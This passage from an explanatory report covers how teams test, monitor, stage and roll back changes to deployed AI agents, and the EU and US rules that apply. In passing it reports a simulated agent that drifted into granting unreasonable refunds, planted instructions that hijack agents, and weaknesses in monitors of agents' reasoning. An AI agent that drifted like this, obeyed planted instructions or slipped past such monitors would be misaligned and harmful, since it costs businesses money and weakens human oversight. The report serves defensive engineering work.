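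Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

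Such prompts can take up a lot of a user's time while stopping few dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on each prompt. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the user would spend around ten hours answering about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command stopped.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product and benefits if people let Claude work for longer. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these biases probably affect its size more than its direction. According to an earlier Anthropic engineering post, the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions on real traffic, so it doesn't seem to reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

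The company found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

People also switch off checks that annoy them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer that considered it too dangerous to let its engineers skip prompts altogether, though they hated "babysitting approval prompts".

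Staff who review an agent's conversations may tire in the same way, although the experiment didn't test this. In the earlier example of a judge with a net detection rate of 0.55, about a third of the flagged conversations had a real fault, which should make it easier for reviewers to stay alert than with permission prompts. If the shop instead asked a manager to approve every refund, nearly all of them would be fine, and the manager might soon approve them without reading them.

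### Changes not made

The interviews contain several examples of improvements that teams postponed or went without. Prompts, tests and the software around an agent come to depend on how one model behaves, and a newer model can break them. Some teams, including one whose agent helps with software development, therefore keep an old model running alongside the new one. This avoids breaking what works, but the teams have to maintain two models, and part of the agent stays on the old one.

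Fine-tuning is another example. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Two of the 14 said that the standard models already met their needs, so they had not given anything up.

Teams may give up the most by limiting what their agents can do. Six interviewed teams restricted their agents to reading data, so an agent could diagnose a fault or suggest an action, but a person had to take the action. Teams also tended to postpone support for images, video and other formats until their text agents were reliable, partly because output in those formats is harder to check. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately trade capability for control. Better tests might let some of them loosen these limits, in which case poor testing is keeping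 their agents from doing more.

Not every such decision is a loss. A skipped upgrade might have contained a regression, and a refund agent without write access can't pay out the wrong amount.

Competition can also lead teams to release a change without checking it. NIST's attendees described a "move fast and break things" attitude among AI developers, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. One attendee said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring if customers won't pay extra for it. The interviews are consistent with this, because 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production, so their users were among the first to encounter some faults.

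### Whether testing slows teams down or speeds them up

This evidence gives good support to the view that checking slows useful change. Companies with heavyweight approval performed worse and had no fewer failures. Permission prompts interrupted developers all day, yet most dangerous commands still got through. Teams stayed on old models and kept their agents' permissions narrow. Writing code has also become so fast that checking it is now a likely bottleneck. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which draws on the firm's own data, reports that developers with AI assistants merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes), while their organizations' delivery measures stayed flat. The gain was lost somewhere between the developer and the customer, probably in review and testing.

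The opposing argument is based on the time that failures take up. A developer who learns within minutes that a change broke something can fix it while the details are fresh, and a team that trusts its tests doesn't need a committee to approve each release. Pan and colleagues found support for this in two teams, one whose agent moves code to new software versions and one whose agent speeds up database queries. Both teams could check their agent's work by compiling it and running tests, which let them improve their agents faster than teams without such quick feedback. Nubank makes a similar argument for its automated judges, though it published no release times.

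DORA's work on AI offers indirect support. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how much a team releases) and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, both throughput and instability rose with AI use. Harvey writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability where a team's practices aren't solid. He also told TechTarget that teams under constant pressure to move faster tend to put stability second.

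DORA's 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, but 61% of developers had never interacted with an AI agent, the journalist Jennifer Riggins said in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). The results are therefore mainly about people who write code with AI assistance. RedMonk (2025) reports that DORA changed both the name and the scope of the report that year, so comparisons with 2024 need some care.

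DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI points the same way. Its model has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). A team that makes 100 changes a month would then have six failures instead of five, or 12 if AI also doubled its output. The post also reports increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These can't both describe the same average team, because the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half, and teams are completing more work, according to the post. The figures may come from averaging over teams in different ways, so neither is a safe basis for an estimate.

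None of this shows that more testing would have prevented the failures. Teams in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and test less, and the surveys can't separate these effects. Circei, whose company sells software for measuring engineering teams, notes that people's answers about AI reflect how fast they feel they are moving, which often differs from the speed recorded in system data.

System data avoids that problem but has others. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarizes an analysis of more than 28 million automated build and test runs at CircleCI, a company that sells this kind of automation. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, and almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. Perhaps those teams had better tests, but they may also have had more money, newer software or stronger engineers.

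At Spotify and Anthropic, the number of code changes grew quickly first, and investment in checks followed. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI helped Spotify more than double the number of changes it merged each month. The company then reworked its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. Anthropic went from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. Riggins told Coelho that Git, the standard tool for managing code, could not keep up and that Anthropic's automated testing broke down, so the company replaced Git with its own system. Both companies evidently thought they needed good tests to keep up the pace, but their experience doesn't show that good tests caused the increase.

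Most of the evidence that checking slows teams concerns people who approve things one at a time, while the evidence that it helps concerns automated tests that give quick and fairly reliable results. An agent usually needs both kinds of check. Code can confirm within seconds that the refund agent requested exactly $40, and tests like that probably let the shop change its prompt more often and with less worry. But a person, or a judge that people have to audit, must decide whether the agent should have made an exception for a loyal customer. The more of the shop's requirements need this kind of judgment, the more its experience will resemble the insurance team's.

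Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much monitoring a deployed agent delays development. The nearest figure is from Anthropic, which found that people using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests among its Team and Enterprise adopters. This figure concerns the approval of single actions during coding, not tests before a release. The users also chose the mode themselves, and the most active developers may have turned it on first.

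Better data may come from observing teams directly. Pan and colleagues are working on follow-up audits of deployed systems. DORA ran no survey in 2026 and is moving towards qualitative and observational research, so there won't be 2026 figures to compare with those from 2025.

A team could measure its own delay by recording when each change was ready, when its tests finished, when it was approved and when it went live. Comparing the months before and after a new release gate could mislead, because other things change too. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's 2026 report describes productivity dipping for one to three months after a team adopts AI. A team that introduced a gate at the same time could easily blame the gate for the dip. Assigning similar low-risk changes at random to a short or a full test suite would give a fairer comparison.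 The team would also have to record each upgrade it considered and dropped, since those never reach the gate.

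## Matching the amount of testing to the risk

Until a team has measured its own delays, it must judge how much testing each change needs. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a company must weigh the cost of regression tests against release speed and the harm a bad release could do. The company can suspend an agent and retest it in full whenever the model changes, test each change in proportion to its risk, or release changes to a few users first and reverse them if something goes wrong.

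### Three policies

The strictest policy comes from banking, where banks keep an inventory of their statistical models and validate each one before use. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that agents don't fit this system, because a provider can replace an agent's model without going through the bank's change control. When that happens, their policy requires the bank to suspend the agent immediately, discard its record of the agent's normal reasoning, repeat the full validation and reinstate the agent only if it passes. They allow no waiver for agents in the two higher risk tiers. A change to the system prompt also triggers validation.

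They assign the tier with a score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10, and A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data has a weight of 0.5, one that reads from an outside service 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, 5. Tier 1 starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2.

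The refund agent reads orders and policy pages and sends payments, so T is 6. Staff see only the exceptions, so A is 4. If the manager rates the possible harm at 5, R is 14.4 and the agent is in Tier 3. At 6, R is 16.8 and the agent is in Tier 2. A one-point difference in a subjective rating therefore determines whether the ban on waivers applies. The payment tool adds only two points to R, so if a team adds it without raising the harm rating, the agent could easily stay in the same tier.

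Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system on 17 simulated agents, using synthetic data and no language model. When one agent failed validation, the system blocked the six that depended on its output and left the other ten running. The test shows that the rules work as designed, but not how many bad updates they would catch or how much the downtime would cost.

Suspension costs little if the team can test the new model while the old one keeps working, but it is expensive if the provider has already made the switch. Staff would need 167 hours a day to take over the shop's 2,000 daily refund conversations at five minutes each. The policy also works only if the bank notices the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software checks the model's version with the provider every hour for Tier 1 agents, but a silent update may not change the version name. A team could use the endpoint tests described earlier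 to trigger suspension, but then every false alarm would stop the agent.

Under risk-based testing, a team spends most of its effort on the changes that could do the most harm. Chishti and colleagues, who come closest to this policy, group tests by risk and call for methods that adapt the amount of testing to save money without neglecting the main risks. To apply this to a particular change, the team has to predict which groups of tests the change could affect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) offers a starting point by sorting changes into those that affect the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and human oversight. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

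Such predictions can be wrong, as two of CERRE's hypothetical cases illustrate. In one, a personnel department lowers the cut-off score in a tool that shortlists job applicants, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In the other, a vendor recalibrates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. A different company's ward monitor uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, so it may get worse at spotting patients in trouble even though nobody has changed the monitor itself. Anthropic's 25-word limit was a real example of a small edit that lowered quality.

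Staged release limits how many people encounter the faults that tests miss. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic adopted it for any change that could make the product less intelligent. Staff still have to recognise such changes in advance. The change that deleted Claude's reasoning was meant to make it cheaper to resume an idle session, so staff might not have chosen it for staged release.

### How staged release and rollback work

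For the refund agent, a staged release could go as follows.

1. The team installs the new version beside the old one and keeps both running.
2. It assigns a small share of customers to the new version at random. Each customer stays on one version, so nobody switches in the middle of a conversation.
3. It draws a control sample of the same size from the old version's conversations over the same hours. A busy weekend or a faulty batch of kettles then affects both samples.
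4. It leaves the share unchanged for a soak period, a set time under observation before wider release.
5. If the results stay within limits fixed in advance, it moves to a larger share and starts a new soak period. If they don't, it rolls back.
6. After full release, it keeps the old version ready for a while.

The soak period may need to last longer than it takes to collect enough conversations. A sample collected on one weekday contains no weekend customers, and a wrongly refused customer may not complain for two weeks. The team should also watch measures other than the failure rate, such as the cost per task. Anthropic believes the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also caused reports of usage limits running out faster than expected, because requests could no longer reuse stored input. A rise in the cost per task might therefore have revealed the fault before anyone could show that answers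 had got worse.

Rollback also takes several steps.

1. The team sends all new conversations to the old version.
2. It stops the new version's unfinished conversations and checks whether each has already led to a payment. Otherwise the old version might pay the same refund again.
3. It restores the old prompt, tool definitions and memory together, since an old prompt may not work with a new tool format.
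4. It lists every task the faulty version handled and corrects the wrong decisions where it can.
5. It keeps the traces, so that someone can find the cause.

A team can return to the old version within minutes if it has kept everything needed to do so. Correcting the faulty version's decisions can take much longer, and some are impossible to correct.

### What a bad release costs, and what waiting costs

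Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and fails on 2% of them, and a new version fails on 4%. Releasing the new version to everyone causes 2,000 extra failures a day, while releasing it to 1% of traffic causes 20. The formula used earlier to compare two versions shows that the team needs about 1,140 tasks from the new version, and the same number from the old one, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 1% of traffic, the new version takes about 27 hours to handle that many tasks.

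The last column of the table assumes that the team has to wait two days after the agent finishes a task to learn whether the task failed, for example because people have to review the conversations.

| Share on the new version | Extra failures per day | Time to collect 1,140 tasks | Extra failures before the team has its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 27 hours | 63 |
| 10% | 200 | 2.7 hours | 423 |
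| 100% | 2,000 | 16 minutes | 4,023 |

If the team learned of each failure immediately, the last column would be about 23 in every row, because 1,140 tasks contain about 23 extra failures however fast the tasks arrive. A small first stage mainly limits the harm while the team waits for results, so it is most useful when failures take a long time to detect. With a full release, the team also loses its simultaneous control sample and has to compare the new version with earlier days.

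The calculation assumes perfect scoring. With the LLM judge from the earlier example, the team would need about 18,000 tasks from each version. At 1% of traffic, the test would take 18 days and cause about 360 extra failures. At 10%, it would take under two days and cause the same number of extra failures, plus those that occur while the team waits for scores.

Now suppose the new version is better and fails on only 1% of tasks. Holding it back from 99% of traffic causes about 990 avoidable failures a day. Confirming the improvement takes about 2,320 tasks per version. At the 1% stage, that takes 2.3 days and allows nearly 2,300 avoidable failures. At 10% of traffic, it takes less than six hours and there are about 210.

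Before the test, the team doesn't know whether the new version is good or bad. Each extra percentage point of traffic on the new version adds 20 failures a day if it is bad and prevents 10 if it is good. If these are the only two possibilities and all failures are equally serious, the break-even point is a one-in-three chance that the version is bad. Below that, sending more traffic to the new version reduces the expected number of failures during the test. But if the failures a bad version adds are each ten times as serious as those a good version prevents, the break-even chance falls to about one in 21.

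This supports starting with a larger share of traffic, or increasing the share sooner, for changes that are unlikely to do serious harm. The shop has much less traffic, so it would have to start with a larger share anyway. If it split its customers evenly between the versions, it would have 1,140 tasks from each in about a day.

### Payments and leaks that rollback cannot undo

Rollback changes which software handles the next task, but it can't recall a payment that has reached a customer's bank account. The shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse or have already spent it. The shop has even less control over leaked data, because the recipient can copy it before the shop notices. After the publisher of postmark-mcp deleted the package, the attacker still had every email the package had forwarded.

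Staged release also works poorly for rare, serious failures. Suppose the new version leaks a customer's address once in 10,000 tasks. At 1% of the larger agent's traffic, a one-week soak has only about an even chance of including at least one leak, while full release would produce about ten a day. Any leak during the soak will also have already harmed a real customer.

Suspending an agent until it passes its tests prevents harm in the meantime, but the tests may miss rare faults. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 samples of a Tier 1 agent's reasoning. Even if an agent made no mistakes in 500 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 600 failures a day at 100,000 tasks a day. More testing would help, but limiting what the agent can do may be cheaper. The payment service could stop paying once the day's total reaches a fixed amount.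 The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours, so that a rollback on the first day could still cancel it.

A team can also run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives copies of real requests and proposes actions without carrying them out. The team compares these proposals with what the old version did. This tests payment decisions on real traffic without risking money, but it doubles the computing bill and can't show how customers would have answered the new version's questions. The team must also disable any tool that changes data or replace it with a fake.

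### Faults that take weeks to appear

All three policies can miss a fault that develops after the tests end. The simulated service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved normally for 50 to 60 rounds, so it would have passed a short validation. Risk-based testing might include a longer run for any agent with memory, but only if the team has thought of that risk. A soak period catches such a fault only if it lasts long enough and includes the conditions that trigger the fault, such as the idle sessions that triggered the bug in Claude Code.

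Narayanan and Nagaraj add continuous monitoring for this reason. Their software converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors and compares the average of the last 100 runs with the average from validation. A moderate difference leads to a human review, and a large one suspends the agent. The software also suspends the agent if reviewers don't settle a moderate warning in time (two days for Tier 1). A poorly calibrated threshold can therefore suspend agents that haven't changed. When they set the threshold with a common method that ignores the difference in sample sizes, the software flagged about 90% of unchanged Tier 1 agents.

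A corrected threshold perfectly separated changed agents from unchanged ones in a simulation. But the simulated changes were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the result is poor evidence that the monitor would detect a gradual decline. Many teams also can't use this method, because some providers hide their models' reasoning.

Small declines can also add up over several releases that each pass their tests. Suppose five new versions in a row each raise the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 3.5%. Detecting the first rise would take about 37,000 tasks per version, so a comparison with the previous version would probably miss it. The team can also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, or with stored results if the provider has withdrawn that model. Or it can leave 1% of customers on the old version for months after a release. If the new version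 has cut failures from 2% to 1%, this causes about ten avoidable failures a day for the larger agent's customers.

A longer soak delays upgrades. A team that observes every model for 30 days, when its provider releases one almost every month, will usually be about one model behind, and the newer model may contain fixes that customers need.

### Urgent security fixes

With a security fix, the old version is the dangerous one. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily tasks contain planted instructions, 6% of them succeed against the old version, and the fix stops them all. A release that spends one day each at 1%, 10% and 50% of tasks would allow about 143 successful attacks that an immediate full release would have prevented. The number might be higher in practice, because an attacker could open several accounts until one reached the old version. Rolling back would also restore the vulnerability.

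A strict suspension policy is a safe way to handle a known weakness if the company can do without the agent. A suspended agent can't leak data or pay an attacker while the team tests the fix properly. If staff can't take over the agent's work, the company has to choose between running the version with the weakness and running a fix it has hardly tested.

Risk-based testing lets a team release an urgent fix before running the full test suite. The team first disables the tool that the attack uses. The refund agent, for example, might keep answering questions but send all refunds to staff. The team then tests the fix against the original attack, variations on it and a short set of ordinary refunds. If these tests pass, the team gives the fix to everyone at once and runs the full suite afterwards. This emergency route needs a deadline for the postponed tests, or teams may start using it for ordinary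 changes too.

The team also has to check that the fix creates no new danger. CERRE describes draft European Commission guidance on cybersecurity law that could serve as a short checklist: does the update introduce new routes for attack, make new attack scenarios possible, or change the likelihood or impact of known risks? A filter that blocks one phrase in delivery notes would probably pass easily. Switching the agent to a new model that resists attacks better would need more testing, because the switch could change every refund decision.

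### An illustration for the refund agent

The table shows one way to combine the policies for a shop with 2,000 conversations a day. The shares and times are rough choices that a team should adjust to its own traffic and losses.

| Change | Tests before release | First stage and soak | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | Automated tests in every risk group | 50% of customers for two days | Staff read the test cases where the decision changed |
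| New model | Paired comparison in every risk group, plus red teaming | 10% for one week | The old model stays available, or staff can take over |
| New tool that only reads data | Tests of tool choice, wrong or missing data, and planted instructions | 10% for three days | Limits on which records the tool can read |
| New tool that spends money | Full suite and red teaming with a fake payment service | 10% for two weeks, with staff approving each payment | A daily spending limit and a delay before payment |

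The wording row includes every risk group because small edits can have wide effects. Automated tests and a short soak save effort. If a wording change affects payment rules, the team should treat it more like a new spending tool.

A tool that only reads data still needs security tests, because it may fetch planted instructions or private information that another tool could send out. The spending tool needs human approval at first, but at 10% of traffic, staff could face up to 200 approvals a day, which is probably enough to cause approval fatigue. The shop would do better to divide the approvals among several people and stop requiring them after two weeks if the results are good.

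### What the law requires when a model changes

The refund agent probably falls outside the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education and certain regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The EU postponed the main requirements in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and says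 the rest are still in development.

A provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before selling a high-risk system. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

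Replacing an AI system's model doesn't automatically require a new assessment. CERRE discusses a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a hiring tool, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on whether the original one covered such updates. That gives vendors a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. The European Commission's *Recital 128* also exempts systems that keep learning in use, provided that the provider defined the changes in advance and the assessment covered them. That exemption might apply to some agents with memory, but it is unlikely to apply to one that learns to give unreasonable refunds.

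CERRE cites EU product guidance that lets a company reassessing a modified product skip tests of aspects the modification didn't affect. For an agent, though, the company may have to run tests to show that a new model left an aspect unaffected.

Silent updates are a problem because the provider of a high-risk system can't assess a change it doesn't know about. The amended Act requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this requirement to demand notice of model changes. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Some companies may therefore leave an older system alone when a better model becomes available.

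In the United States, the most developed rules for changes approved in advance come from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that it generally requires a further submission when the device has to change. A predetermined change control plan can make that submission unnecessary. The FDA recommends that each plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. A model change outside the plan may need a new submission.

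The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, used such a plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients. This resembles a release gate with pass marks that the regulator has approved in advance.

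Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a later study that also found that most manufacturers don't use them, which it called a "missed opportunity". Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices, so the low figure doesn't show that the plans are too burdensome. A plan would probably be harder to write for a device that runs on a hosted model, since the manufacturer can't say in advance how the provider will train the next version.

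Separately, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, including for changes to the system, its data or the way people use it. High-impact AI is mainly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When a vendor replaces a model, the agency has to look for harmful effects and deal with them, but the memorandum doesn't require full revalidation of every new model. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.
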